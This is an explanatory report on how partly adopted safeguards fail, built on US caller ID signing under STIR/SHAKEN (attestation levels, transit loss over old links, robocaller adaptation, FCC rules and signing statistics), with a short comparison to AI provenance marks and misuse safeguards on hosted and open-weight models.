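# What caller ID, email and HTTPS rollouts show about partly adopted AI safeguards

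## Why a safeguard that only some providers use can fail

Telephone networks, email and the web all came into wide use without a reliable way to check where a call, message or page came from. Engineers later added authentication to each, which checks that a call, message or website comes from the number, domain or site it claims, but not that the sender is honest. People already depended on these systems, so nobody could switch them off and start again, and protected and unprotected traffic ran side by side for years. Artificial intelligence (AI) safeguards are now in a similar position, because some providers apply them and others do not.

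The United States, Canada and France require phone companies to sign calls under a framework named STIR/SHAKEN, but a call can lose its signature on the way. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (Adei, Madathil and colleagues, 2025) traces one such call. The caller's phone company checks that she may use the number that will appear on the other person's screen. It writes the details of the call into a small digital token, signs the token and places it in the message that sets up the call. It then hands the call to another company, which it has chosen for price, reliability or its own policy reasons. The second company sends the call onward over an older kind of link, time-division multiplexing (TDM), whose signalling has no room for the token, so the token is removed. The call still goes through, but the last phone company on the route receives it unsigned, and it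 looks just like a call from a fraudster who made the number up.

Adei and colleagues call this the partial deployment problem. The token is lost if any company along a call's route does not support it. They imagine 50 of the more than 7,300 American providers agreeing to offer their customers strong authentication. Routes change often, and any carrier outside the group can drop the token, so the 50 get little benefit from their spending until almost everyone else joins. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US phone companies, says in its notice *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025) that the loss of signatures on old links often cancels the value of what providers spent on signing. It also leads companies further down the route to label legitimate calls as spam or block them.

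### Signatures, keys and certificates

A digital signature is a number that the signer computes from a piece of data and a secret number called a private key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed this data and that nobody has changed it since. It does not hide the data, according to *digital signature*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). If someone alters a signed call record, the check will fail, but if they delete the signature, the record will look as if nobody ever signed it. The receiver can catch the deletion only by expecting a signature and treating its absence as a warning.

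A public key alone is weak evidence of who owns it, since a fraudster can generate a key pair and publish the public key under a bank's name. Certificates address this problem. According to NIST's *Public key certificate*, a certificate identifies a key's owner, contains the public key and is signed by a trusted party, the certificate authority (the phone industry says "certification authority"). A receiver who trusts the authority checks the certificate, then uses the public key in it to check the signature on the call or website.

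The arrangement depends on authorities issuing certificates carefully. Eleven authorities served the American phone network in April 2026, according to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a later notice with the same title. To get a certificate, a phone company must present a credential from the industry's policy administrator, and it must do so again when the certificate expires. Even so, FCC staff had heard anecdotally that certain authorities issue a disproportionate number of the certificates used for improperly graded calls. As far as the agency knew, the industry body that oversees the authorities had never suspended or removed one.

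### Four questions to ask of a rollout

Published adoption figures tend to combine several things. For instance, TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that, of the calls that reached customers of TransNexus, a vendor of call-signing software, 54.8% arrived with a signature. The remaining 45.2% includes both calls that nobody signed and calls that lost their signature on the way, which need different remedies. It is more useful to ask four separate questions.

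A safeguard's coverage is the share of traffic, content or use to which providers apply it. Readers can interpret a coverage figure only if they know what it is a share of and where it was measured. The uncovered share comes from non-adopters, which are providers that can send or produce the same thing without the safeguard. American law, for example, cannot make a foreign phone company sign its calls.

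The TDM link is a legacy path, an older route or format that still works but cannot carry the protection. It causes transit loss, the removal of a signature or mark between sender and receiver. Adei and colleagues note that phone companies also routinely end a call session at the edge of their own network and start a new one, for billing and routing, and that this frequently strips the signature too. Some of the loss may be deliberate. ACA International, a trade body for debt collectors, and others told the FCC that scammers send calls over TDM links to remove the signature. This is an allegation from an interested party, though the tactic would cost little.

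A safeguard can fail if the receiving side does not enforce it. Enforcement is what the receiving side does when a check fails or is missing, which may be to do nothing, give a warning, or block. In May 2026, almost five years after the deadline for American phone companies to start signing calls, the FCC was still only proposing to make them block unsigned calls arriving over modern links. Enforcement can also come from a gatekeeper, a company that controls enough of the receiving side to make others adopt the safeguard. Large mailbox providers have done this for email, and browser makers have done it for the web.

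Each signed call carries an attestation level, a grade assigned by the company that signs it. An A means that the company knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number. A B means that it knows the customer but has not verified that link, and a C commonly marks a call that it passed on from elsewhere, such as from abroad. The system relies on the company to grade accurately. Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 calls that displayed a false number and played an AI imitation of President Biden's voice, and the signatures on those calls were mathematically valid. Even an accurate A does not show that the caller is honest, since a swindler who calls from their own number can correctly receive one.

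The answers affect one another. If phone companies begin to block unsigned calls, a false A-level attestation becomes more valuable to a fraudster. The FCC asked whether its blocking proposal would push bad providers to abandon modern connections and send all their calls over older TDM networks, where the rule would not apply.

### Displacement, and two views of how much it matters

That worry is about displacement, a term from criminology that here means attackers moving from a protected path to one with less protection or none. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement*, part of a guide for American police, lists five forms: offenders may change the time, place, target, method or type of crime. A robocaller who moves from signed routes to TDM links has changed method. If the robocaller quits and a newcomer takes over the business, criminologists call it replacement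 instead.

Displacement can offset only part of a measure's benefit. In the guide's example, a measure prevents 100 crimes where it applies while 50 more occur next door, for a net reduction of 50. The guide calls displacement benign when the crimes that move do less harm than before, and malign when the move makes matters worse, for example by shifting crime onto more vulnerable people. The opposite effect, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits, can occur when offenders overestimate how far a measure reaches and stay away from places it does not protect.

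People who work on these systems disagree about what to expect from a partly adopted safeguard. Some expect protection to stay low until coverage is nearly complete, because an attacker needs only one unprotected route. Transaction Network Services, which sells call-analysis services to phone companies, told the FCC that bad actors "will exploit call origination points with the weakest protections." *Robocalls* (Nassar, 2026) reports a similar explanation for why caller ID signing has not reduced the volume of robocalls. The system cannot fully authenticate calls that start abroad or cross an old circuit, and robocallers have adapted to those gaps. Someone who places calls by computer may only need to switch suppliers to do this.

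The other view is that moving leaves attackers worse off. They may pay more, reach fewer victims or work with worse tools, and some will give up. The best evidence for this comes from conventional crime. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* summarises a review by the criminologists Guerette and Bowers of 102 evaluations of crime prevention projects. The evaluators looked for displacement 572 times and found it in 26% of those checks. In 27%, they found diffusion of benefits, meaning that crime also fell beyond the project's target. In 13 studies with enough data to compare the amounts, less crime moved to other places, on average, than was prevented. The explanation is that offenders know a limited number of places and methods, and learning new ones takes time and carries risk. When Sweden introduced new identification procedures for cheques, cheque fraud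 fell sharply and researchers found no sign that it had turned into other crimes.

The 26% figure can't be applied directly to phone fraud or AI. Nearly half of the tests were for movement from one physical place to another, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that researchers can miss offenders who move to another jurisdiction or take up internet fraud. A separate review by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, *the unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, found some form of displacement in 38 of 69 studies, or 55%. The two figures are closer than they look because CREST counted whole studies, and one study can test for several forms of displacement and find only one, while the 26% figure counts each test separately. Neither figure measures how much crime moved.

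Evidence from online crime is thinner and supports both sides. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) reviews a decade of action against "booters", websites that rent out attacks to knock other sites offline. In 2017 PayPal closed accounts associated with booters, whose revenue dropped significantly before they turned to cryptocurrency. The largest hacking forum of the time shut its booter section and banned the adverts. Booters then had no common place to reach customers, who scattered across Discord and Telegram channels. But the declines were often short-lived, and business moved to other booters. On crime forums, some users said they had switched sites, while others said they had stopped.

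Much of the disagreement is about who the attackers are and how easily they can reach an unprotected route. According to the policing research, displacement is more likely when offenders make a career of crime, do it for money, or have a familiar alternative close at hand. A commercial robocaller meets all three conditions. Someone who makes a fake picture of a colleague on a whim, using an app already on their phone, fits them poorly and may not bother to look for another tool.

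### Two AI safeguards in the same position

A provenance mark records how a piece of media was made. It is either signed metadata, which travels with the file and relies on the same keys and certificates as a signed phone call, or a watermark, a pattern in the image or sound that detection software can find. Misuse safeguards, by contrast, protect hosted AI models, which people use through the servers of the developer or a cloud company. Whoever runs the servers can check requests, refuse some of them and close the accounts of people who persist. An open-weight model has no such point of control, because anyone can download its trained parameters and run or alter them on their own machines.

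The table lists the equivalent of the legacy path, the non-adopter and the gatekeeper in each case, with caller ID for comparison.

| Safeguard | Legacy path | Non-adopter | Gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller ID signing | TDM links | Phone companies that do not sign, many of them abroad | Large phone companies that deliver calls |
| Provenance marks | Screenshots, re-recordings, and file formats or upload systems that drop metadata | Image, video and voice tools that add no mark | Large social platforms and search engines; makers of browsers and phones |
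| Misuse safeguards on hosted models | Copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded | Developers that release open-weight models; hosts that run models without checks | No close match; cloud companies and sites that distribute model weights come nearest |

Provenance marks work much like caller ID on a phone call. A tool attaches the mark at the source, the file passes through other companies' systems, and the recipient may or may not check the mark. All four questions therefore apply unchanged.

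Two of the questions change for hosted models, because nothing travels to a receiver. The survival question becomes whether a model's trained refusal of dangerous requests lasts once outsiders can alter its parameters. The truthfulness question becomes whether users tell the company the truth about who they are and what they want the answer for. The larger difference is that hosted models have no gatekeeper, so their entry in that column is blank. A phone company can reject an unsigned call, but someone who receives a fraudulent letter cannot require its author to have used a model with safeguards.

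Switching tools is also harder in some cases than in others. An unmarked picture looks the same as a marked one, so a forger who changes tools may lose nothing unless platforms treat unmarked pictures with suspicion. Someone who leaves a hosted model for an open-weight one has to find hardware to run it, or a host that doesn't check how it is used, and loses any advantage in ability the hosted model has.

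## Caller ID authentication in the United States: the mandate, the exemptions and the share of calls signed

Most American phone companies have had to sign calls since 30 June 2021. Congress set that deadline in the TRACED Act of December 2019, a law against illegal robocalls. The act limited the duty to the parts of the phone network that run on internet protocol (IP), because older parts cannot carry the signature. By August 2026, just over half of the calls that TransNexus' customers received were signed.

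### One call, from signing to checking

STIR/SHAKEN combines two sets of standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, developed STIR, which specifies how to sign caller ID. The phone industry standards body ATIS and the SIP Forum, an industry association, developed SHAKEN, which settles choices that STIR left open so that every company signs in the same way.

When a dental practice phones a patient, the practice's phone company, known as the originating provider, must first choose an attestation level. Under the ATIS conditions that the FCC lists, the company can give the call an A only if it knows the customer, has verified the customer's link to the number, and puts the call onto the IP network itself. The last condition also applies to a B.

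The company then creates a signed token called a PASSporT (Personal Assertion Token), which contains the calling number, the attestation level, the company's name and its digital signature. To start a call on an IP network, the company sends a Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) message, which has labelled lines at the top like an email. One of these lines, the Identity header, carries the PASSporT and the location of the public key that others need to check it. The FCC describes this step as encryption, although the contents stay readable.

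The call may pass through several intermediate providers before it reaches the patient's phone company, the terminating provider. Intermediate providers must pass the header along unless they have to remove it to complete the call or reasonably believe that it threatens the security of their network. The terminating provider retrieves the public key and checks the signature. It can then use the result, along with the attestation level, in the software it uses to label or block calls.

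Honest callers do not always get an A. If the practice rents its numbers from one company and places its calls through another, the second company may not be able to confirm that the practice holds the numbers. If the practice bought its service from a reseller, the originating provider may know only the reseller. The FCC calls this a knowledge gap. One remedy is a delegate certificate, which lets the company that assigned a number vouch for the customer's right to use it. The FCC has proposed recognising these certificates as proof but has so far not required originating providers to accept them. The ATIS standard also lets each company decide what counts as a legitimate right to use a number, so two companies can grade the same customer differently.

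An older link can interrupt caller ID authentication because many older networks set up calls with Signaling System No. 7, whose messages have no Identity header. Where such a network meets an IP network, a gateway translates the SIP message into the older format, keeping the details needed to connect the call and dropping the PASSporT. If the call later returns to an IP network, another gateway writes a new SIP message from the remaining details.

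### Who may sign, and who can lose the right

A company named iconectiv, the policy administrator, issues the credentials for signing calls under rules written by an industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025) lists the conditions for getting them. An applicant needs a current revenue form on file with the FCC and an industry company code. It must also either appear in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database with the right certification or have direct access to toll-free numbers. Until May 2021, the Governance Authority also required direct access to ordinary phone numbers, which excluded companies that obtained their numbers from others.

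The Governance Authority can revoke the credential of a company that breaks its agreement, for example by grading calls improperly, but it has rarely acted without prompting. It told FCC staff that the only credentials it had permanently revoked on its own initiative were those of companies that had not paid their fees or had not supplied the revenue data used to calculate them. It has revoked others after FCC enforcement action. When it pursued complaints about improper grading, the companies corrected the problem and either kept their credentials or got them back.

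The FCC suspects that the Governance Authority relies on an overly formal complaints process and may be too forgiving. In May 2026 it proposed that the Authority collect information from call-analysis companies and from the Industry Traceback Group, which traces suspected illegal calls to their source. It also asked whether ten business days would be long enough to review evidence and act. Speed matters because a dishonest company can send many calls in a short time, and its signatures remain valid until it loses its right to sign.

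### The timetable and the database

Congress set one deadline, but the FCC spread the work over several years.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2019 | Congress passes the TRACED Act |
| September 2020 | The FCC grants extensions, including one to June 2023 for companies with 100,000 or fewer lines |
| April 2021 | The Robocall Mitigation Database opens |
| 30 June 2021 | Main deadline for signing calls on IP networks |
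| 30 June 2022 | Deadline for small companies without their own network facilities, brought forward by a year |
| 30 June 2023 | Deadline for small companies with their own facilities |
| 2023 | The duty to sign reaches gateway providers and some other intermediate providers |
| November 2024 | The FCC adopts rules on third-party signing, which take effect in September 2025 |
| April 2025 | The FCC proposes authentication on non-IP networks |
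| May 2026 | The FCC proposes blocking unsigned IP calls and tightening attestation |
| July 2026 | The FCC proposes stricter rules for the database |

The economic case for the small companies' extension was that signing would cost them a lot relative to their revenue, few vendors served them, and they had only a small share of subscribers. But because the extension was based on size, it included some of the companies where signing was most needed. The FCC came to see small companies without their own facilities as likely sources of illegal robocalls, and cut their extension by a year.

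The FCC's next rules covered calls that arrive unsigned. A gateway provider is the first American company to receive a call from abroad. The FCC cannot make the foreign company sign, so it requires the gateway provider to sign unsigned calls that display American numbers and continue over IP. Among other intermediate providers, only the first in the path must sign, and only when it receives an unsigned call directly from the originating provider. If an older, non-IP link removes the signature further along, no later company has to replace it.

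Under the third-party rules, a phone company may pay a vendor to sign its calls, but it must choose the attestation level itself and have the vendor sign with the phone company's certificate. If the vendor used its own certificate, the signature would identify the vendor, and investigators would still have to find out which phone company had accepted the call.

A phone company may accept calls directly from another only if the other has a filing in the Robocall Mitigation Database. Companies file details of their business, state whether they have adopted STIR/SHAKEN, and describe what they do to prevent illegal calls. At first only originating and terminating providers had to file, and only those with an extension of the STIR/SHAKEN deadline had to submit a plan for preventing illegal calls. The FCC later extended both duties to every company in the call path. The database held more than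 11,000 filings in July 2026, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026).

The FCC can penalize a company heavily by removing it from the database, because downstream companies may then no longer accept calls directly from it. Yet a filing is weak evidence that a company signs its calls. A company that signs nothing can stay in the database if it claims an exemption, and the check applies to the company rather than to each call, so unsigned calls still pass. The July 2026 proposals aim to keep dishonest companies out, make them easier to remove and stop them from returning under another name. Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* reports that state attorneys general have also advised the FCC on strengthening the database.

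None of the proposals from April 2025, May 2026 or July 2026 appears to have become a final rule by early December 2026. The FCC has instead acted on access to phone numbers. *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers* (Mack, 2026) reports that the agency voted on 19 November to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from obtaining American numbers directly. Internet phone companies in general must also meet new certification requirements to get direct access, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. These measures affect who can hold a number but do not increase the share of calls that companies sign.

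### The exemptions that remain

Two hardship extensions remain, and few companies claim them. The first covers companies that cannot obtain the credential needed to sign calls. In December 2025 the FCC reported that 105 filings claimed it, or 1.13% of the database. A fuller review raised the count to 338, or 3.2%, but the FCC found that 272 of these companies had actually claimed that they did not control the network equipment needed to sign, which is a different claim. Another 57 gave inadequate reasons, such as relying on the next company in the chain to sign for them. The FCC has proposed abolishing this extension. The second covers small companies that originate calls by satellite using American numbers, and only nine have claimed it.

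The exemption for companies that don't control their network will probably last. It covers many resellers, which sell phone service over another company's equipment. Their calls may still carry a signature, because the company that runs the equipment has to sign them, but that company often knows little about the caller. The FCC has proposed requiring the reseller, which knows the customer, to choose the attestation level and the network company to apply it. The FCC itself noted that this could oblige the network company to sign an A-level attestation it cannot check.

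The exemption for non-IP networks matters most for coverage. Congress wrote it into the TRACED Act, and it lasts until a method of authenticating calls on those networks is developed and reasonably available. In the meantime, a company with old equipment must either upgrade or take part in industry work on a solution, which is much cheaper than upgrading.

### How many calls arrive signed

Since April 2021, TransNexus has published the monthly share of calls that arrive signed, based on calls its customers receive from other phone companies. The share has not risen steadily, and the FCC cites a fall from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025) reports the lowest signed share in 18 months, even though more companies were signing calls, which it describes as "a strong upward trend" in participation. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN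 statistics from December 2025* attributes the low share to calls crossing non-IP links. The company suspects that some providers choose those routes on purpose to hide that they signed the calls, but it has not shown how often this happens.

| Period | Calls signed on arrival | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 49% | TransNexus, cited by the FCC |
| September 2025 | 38.0% | TransNexus |
| December 2025 | 44.4% | TransNexus |
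| August 2026 | 54.8% | TransNexus |

The recent rise may partly reflect a change in who was counted. The share was 44.9% in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from January 2026* (2026), so more than half of the increase since September 2025 came after that month. TransNexus described its sample as "well over a hundred" phone companies until then, and as "hundreds" from its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from February 2026* (2026) onward. The new wording does not prove that the sample changed much, and the number of other companies whose signed calls reached it grew only from 1,494 in December to 1,557 in February. But if companies that joined the sample during the year had better connections than earlier ones, the series would overstate the improvement in the network as a whole.

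TransNexus reports that in August 33.8% of calls arrived with an A, 5.7% with a B and 8.0% with a C, which adds up to 47.5% rather than the reported total of 54.8%. There was a smaller gap in December 2025, when the levels added up to 41.7% and the reported total was 44.4%. TransNexus does not explain the gaps. The totals may include signatures from which its software could not read a valid level, or the two figures may be percentages of different sets of calls. Either way, only about a third of calls reached the sample with an A, the one level at which the signing provider vouches for the caller's right to use the number.

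The share of calls that arrive signed is the share signed at the start multiplied by the share of those signatures that survive transit, so it cannot show by itself how much of the shortfall is transit loss. If 54.8% of calls arrived signed, 45.2% of signatures would have been lost in transit if companies had signed every call, but only about 22% if they had signed 70% of calls. The FCC once stated that "as many as" 57.2% of calls that may have been signed reach their destination unsigned. It got this figure by subtracting an arrival share of 42.8% from 100%, so it is only an upper limit on transit loss.

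The signed share also depends on which carriers exchange the calls. In 2023, 85% of the traffic between seven large carriers (AT&T, Charter, Comcast, Lumen, T-Mobile, UScellular and Verizon) was signed, according to the call-analysis vendor Transaction Network Services (TNS, 2024). Smaller operators lagged behind these carriers in signing calls. TNS still described a divide between large and small carriers in its 2026 release, and one of its managers said that smaller ones face "a fundamentally different financial calculus" when they consider upgrading.

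Some calls also lack signatures because the originating provider never signed them. ZipDX, a communications company, told the FCC that the originating provider had signed the call in about 65% of tracebacks. The FCC took this to suggest that the other 35% were unsigned from the start. Tracebacks concern suspected illegal calls, so the percentages may differ for ordinary traffic, but they suggest that better links alone would not bring coverage to 100%.

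The TNS and TransNexus figures are compatible because they measure different traffic. TNS's 85% covers calls between carriers that have the money to modernise and strong reasons to connect over IP. TransNexus counts calls that reach its customers from companies of all sizes, and many of those calls have passed through intermediate providers. Neither sample represents all American calls. TransNexus also sells software for signing calls and for carrying signatures across old links, so evidence that signatures are lost in transit helps its business. TNS sells call analysis to carriers, including large ones whose progress it praises.

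### Carrying a signature past an old link

Engineers have two ways to save the signature without replacing the old equipment. The in-band method sends authentication information inside the older network's signalling messages. The companies on either side of a link have to agree on how to share this information, and they rely on that agreement for trust. The messages have limited space, so they can't carry all the additional information that a modern signed call can. Some old equipment cannot use the method at all. GCI, an Alaskan phone company, told the FCC that many rural exchanges in Alaska lack the signalling system the method requires.

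The out-of-band method sends the PASSporT over the internet while the call travels over the phone network. The company on one side of an old link publishes the PASSporT to a server called a call placement service, and the company on the other side retrieves it and matches it to the call. In the version that ATIS approved in 2021, many servers share records, so the two companies can use different ones. In a newer version, approved in December 2024, the companies at each old link agree on a server in advance. Every company with an old link in the path must then use this version or the PASSporT will not arrive, so the original problem returns, and a single company that has not adopted the method can prevent it from working for the others.

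The FCC proposed in April 2025 to find that the in-band method and the 2021 out-of-band version are ready for use. Companies with non-IP networks would then have to adopt at least one or finish moving to IP. Under the proposal's modest test, a method would count as effective if it authenticates calls as its standard describes, even if it does not work for every call. The evidence of real use was limited and old. TransNexus knew of about 50 companies using the out-of-band method, according to filings from December 2022 and January 2023.

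Industry groups disagree about the risks of out-of-band authentication. CTIA, which represents wireless carriers, argued that the 2021 version creates large-scale security risks, including to customers' call records. ATIS has noted that every server could see the calling patterns of every participating company, and that an attacker might capture a genuine PASSporT and replay it. Retrieving the PASSporT may also delay the call, and if it arrives too late, a signed call will look unsigned. NTCA, which represents rural phone companies, replied that the standard already addresses the privacy concern and that the remaining risks resemble those of ordinary phone calls. Wabash Communications, a small company that had used the method for over a year by August 2021, reported that it worked very well.

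The cost estimates differ enormously, but they may all be accurate for the companies concerned, because a large carrier with an extensive old network could have to spend far more than a rural company with a few switches. TelcoBridges, an equipment vendor, priced the gateway devices that some companies would need at roughly $1,000 to $40,000 each. USTelecom, a trade association, said one of its members might have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars because it could need new equipment at almost every old switch.

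Cable companies raised a more basic objection through their trade association, NCTA, arguing that money spent on authentication for old links would weaken the incentive to replace them. The FCC agrees that a complete move to IP would be the best solution. But the FCC had already heard this argument in 2022, and the links were still removing signatures in 2026. An interim remedy is more useful the longer the transition takes, and companies that would rather not pay for the remedy or the transition have a reason to say that the transition is close.

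Under its May 2026 proposals, the FCC would forbid companies to choose a non-IP route on purpose when they could use an IP one. It declined to adopt a similar ban in 2020 because it did not want to interfere with routing so early in the rollout. The proposals would also require every intermediate provider to sign any unsigned call that it receives from an old network and sends on over IP. The FCC argues for blocking unsigned calls on IP links because, with those duties in place, such calls would nearly always indicate a breach. The blocking rule would exempt emergency and other public safety calls, and would not apply to gateway providers receiving calls from abroad.

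These changes would raise the signed share faster than they would restore information about callers. An intermediate provider does not know the caller, so it can give only a C. If the dental practice's call started with an A and crossed an old link, it would arrive with a C from a company in the middle of the route. That signature would help investigators find where the call had left the old network, but the patient's phone company could not use it to confirm that the number was genuine. The share of calls arriving with an A would therefore be a better measure of success than the total signed share.

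### France and the United Kingdom

A French law of July 2020 requires operators to authenticate caller numbers and to cut off calls when the authentication system is not used or cannot confirm the number. The duty took effect in October 2024, which gave operators four years to prepare. American companies had a much earlier deadline for signing calls, but an unsigned call could still get through.

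The United Kingdom's regulator, Ofcom, consulted on caller ID authentication in 2023 and announced in February 2024 that it would not go ahead with a signing mandate at that stage. It cited the system's cost and complexity, and the time needed to introduce it while older networks were still in use. It chose to concentrate on other measures, including blocking calls from abroad that falsely display British numbers. A phone company can block these calls as they enter the country without the cooperation of every other company on the route, so blocking offers some protection from the first day, but it does not stop false numbers on calls that start inside the country.

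## How robocallers adapted to signed calls

Robocallers adapted to caller ID signing mainly by getting their own calls signed. By May 2024, about 80% of the unsolicited calls that reached two American research systems were signed, and more than half of those signatures were at level A. The number of unsolicited calls has probably fallen since 2019, but nobody has shown that signing caused the fall.

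### Calls to numbers that nobody uses

*Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points* (Prasad, Nahapetyan and Reaves, 2024) analysed calls to two honeypots. A phone honeypot is a set of unused numbers connected to equipment that logs and records incoming calls. Nearly all the calls are unsolicited, although a few are misdials or meant for a number's previous owner.

North Carolina State University's honeypot, the Robocall Observatory, received just over 10 million calls between April 2019 and May 2024. When it answered, it played a recorded "Hello" and then recorded for up to 60 seconds. The other honeypot, a commercial system named RRAPTOR, received 948,775 calls between January and May 2024. It plays a series of recorded prompts to keep the caller talking.

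| Attestation level | Observatory, Nov 2021 to May 2024 | Observatory, 2024 only | RRAPTOR, Jan to May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30.4% | 51.2% | 44.3% |
| B | 21.6% | 13.8% | 12.8% |
| C | 9.5% | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| Unsigned | 38.5% | 20.7% | 18.4% |

The Observatory's overall figure for level A, 30.4%, is much lower than RRAPTOR's 44.3%, but it includes two earlier years, when a smaller share of robocalls was signed. About 60% of the Observatory's calls carried a signature in November 2021, when it began recording them, and about 80% did in May 2024. In 2024 the two honeypots had similar shares of unsigned calls. Their samples were largely independent, since only about 3% of the numbers that called RRAPTOR also called the Observatory in the same months.

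Unsolicited calls to the honeypots were more likely to be signed than ordinary calls to TransNexus' customers, only 49% of which were signed in October 2024. This does not prove that robocallers sign more often than honest callers, because the Observatory gets its phone service from Bandwidth, an internet phone company, and its calls may cross fewer of the old links that remove signatures. But the comparison does rule out the idea that most robocalls are unsigned.

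Prasad and colleagues give several reasons why signing did not cut robocalls sharply. They compare a signature to a postmark, which shows where a letter entered the mail but does not vouch for its writer. Non-IP links remove signatures, and the short rollout timetable caused so many faults that phone companies could not authenticate many legitimate calls. Robocallers also obtained legitimate numbers, and phone companies signed their calls. Signing also left robocalling so profitable that more call centres break the law than regulators have the resources to pursue.

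### Whether there are fewer robocalls

Prasad and colleagues estimate that unsolicited calls declined by 25% to 50% over the five years, and they don't attribute the decline to any single factor. A 2020 study of the Observatory had found a steady rate. In the newer totals, the Observatory received about 7,200 calls a day through October 2021 and about 3,450 a day after that, a 52% fall that supports the upper end of the estimated range.

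But the trend is uneven. A straight line fitted to the monthly totals explains only 23% of their variation, and its reported slope, 127 fewer calls a month, would mean a fall of only about 5% in five years. Unwanted-call complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, showed almost no trend between 2020 and 2024. Victims reported losing more money in 2023 than in 2022, even though the Observatory received fewer calls.

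YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, estimated that Americans received 50 to 55 billion robocalls a year for five years. Its estimate for the twelve months to July 2026 was lower, at 48.7 billion, but volume had risen 15% from a low in October 2025.

YouMail and the Observatory count different calls. YouMail estimates all automated calls nationwide, including appointment reminders and other calls that people want. The Observatory's honeypot receives few wanted calls because its numbers don't belong to real customers or patients. If businesses made more reminder calls while scammers made fewer calls, YouMail's total could stay level while the Observatory's fell. Robocallers may also stop calling numbers that never lead to a sale, in which case the honeypot would show a decline that ordinary people did not experience.

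The difference in dates explains only part of the gap. The Observatory's record starts in 2019, before the period when YouMail's figures were level, but the number of calls it recorded kept falling during that period, to about 2,400 a day in early 2024.

YouMail also reclassified calls in May 2026. This can move calls between categories such as scams, telemarketing and reminders even if callers behave as before, so category figures from before and after that month are not directly comparable. If the change also affected which calls count as robocalls, it could account for some of the recent rise.

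Complaints to the FCC suggest that the types of unwanted calls may have changed more than the total number of calls. The FCC's *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025), a report to Congress, counts complaints by the part of the law the caller allegedly broke.

| Year | False caller ID | Sales calls to numbers on the Do Not Call list |
|---|---|---|
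| 2020 | 53,763 | 92,043 |
| 2021 | 57,075 | 97,677 |
| 2022 | 39,744 | 70,753 |
| 2023 | 31,594 | 57,917 |
| 2024 | 29,180 | 73,028 |

From 2021 to 2024, complaints about false caller ID fell by 49%, while complaints about sales calls fell by 25%. In 2024 the two moved in opposite directions. This pattern would fit callers switching from made-up numbers to real ones, but the evidence is weak because people often cannot tell whether a number is false, and one complaint can count in both categories.

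Even a clear fall in robocalls after 2021 would not show that signing worked, because a before-and-after comparison cannot separate its effect from those of other measures. The Robocall Mitigation Database opened two months before the main signing deadline, and phone companies were also blocking and labelling more calls.

### Ways around the signature

Robocallers don't need to fake a number if they have a real one. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026) and two other advocacy groups told the FCC that callers can rent numbers temporarily, so even an A-level call is not always safe.

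Robocallers can also change numbers faster than anyone can learn to distrust the old ones. RRAPTOR's calls came from 544,129 different numbers, an average of fewer than two calls per number. Prasad and colleagues found that if one honeypot had blocked every number that had called the other, it would have stopped at most 16% of the Observatory's calls and 10% of RRAPTOR's. In November 2026 the FCC tightened the conditions for getting numbers directly, but a robocaller can still rent them from a company that already holds some.

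Other robocallers rely on a phone company that does little checking or is part of the scheme. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A or B attestation. None should have had an A, because the callers had no right to the numbers.

Established companies also sign calls carelessly. TNS found that in the first half of 2025, certain large carriers gave an A to about 8% of calls from invalid numbers, which no customer can have a right to use. Smaller carriers gave an A to 57% of such calls. The FCC blames improper attestations on vague standards and dishonest providers, and calls each the main cause. TNS's figures suggest that both matter. Clearer rules would help a large carrier that makes mistakes, but would do little to change a company that is paid to ignore abuse.

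Some robocallers may avoid the signature by sending calls over old, non-IP circuits. In a 2025 release carried by Business Wire, TNS reported that the share of signed calls between smaller carriers fell by nearly 25% in 2024 and that robocallers had exploited those carriers' old circuits. A carrier may also choose an old circuit because it is cheap, so the fall in signing does not show how many calls were sent that way to avoid the signature.

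A SIM box places calls through many mobile SIM cards, so each call appears to come from an ordinary mobile phone. The mobile carrier sees one of its own numbers on its own network and may sign the call on that basis. Haraburda, a product lead at TNS, recommends looking for the patterns these devices produce, such as rapid switching between SIM cards. Little public evidence shows how many American robocalls come from SIM boxes.

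Robocallers have also found ways around defences other than signing. Prasad and colleagues identified 362 campaigns that delivered messages straight to voicemail, so the recipient never saw a warning such as "Scam Likely" on a ringing phone. Other callers wait for a reply before continuing their pitch, so a honeypot that answers only with "hello" doesn't record the rest.

Robocallers could also switch from calls to text messages, which STIR/SHAKEN does not sign, but the evidence that they have is poor. Since September 2024 the FCC has required mobile companies to block texts that appear to come from certain numbers, such as unused ones. The rule shows that regulators were worried about scam texts, but not that the people sending them used to make robocalls. The FCC's complaint counts cannot show whether robocallers switched, because its legal category for robocalls includes texts to mobile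 phones, and the honeypots recorded only voice calls.

Scam texts could rise while scam calls fall without one causing the other, since scammers may use texts because texts are cheap and people read them. To show that callers switched to texts after a phone company cut off their calls, investigators would need to find the same operators, scripts or callback numbers in later texts.

### What tracebacks found

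A traceback starts with the company that delivered a suspicious call and works backwards. Each company's records show only which company handed it the call, so investigators have to ask each one in turn. The Industry Traceback Group handles more than 300 requests a month, and companies must answer within 24 hours.

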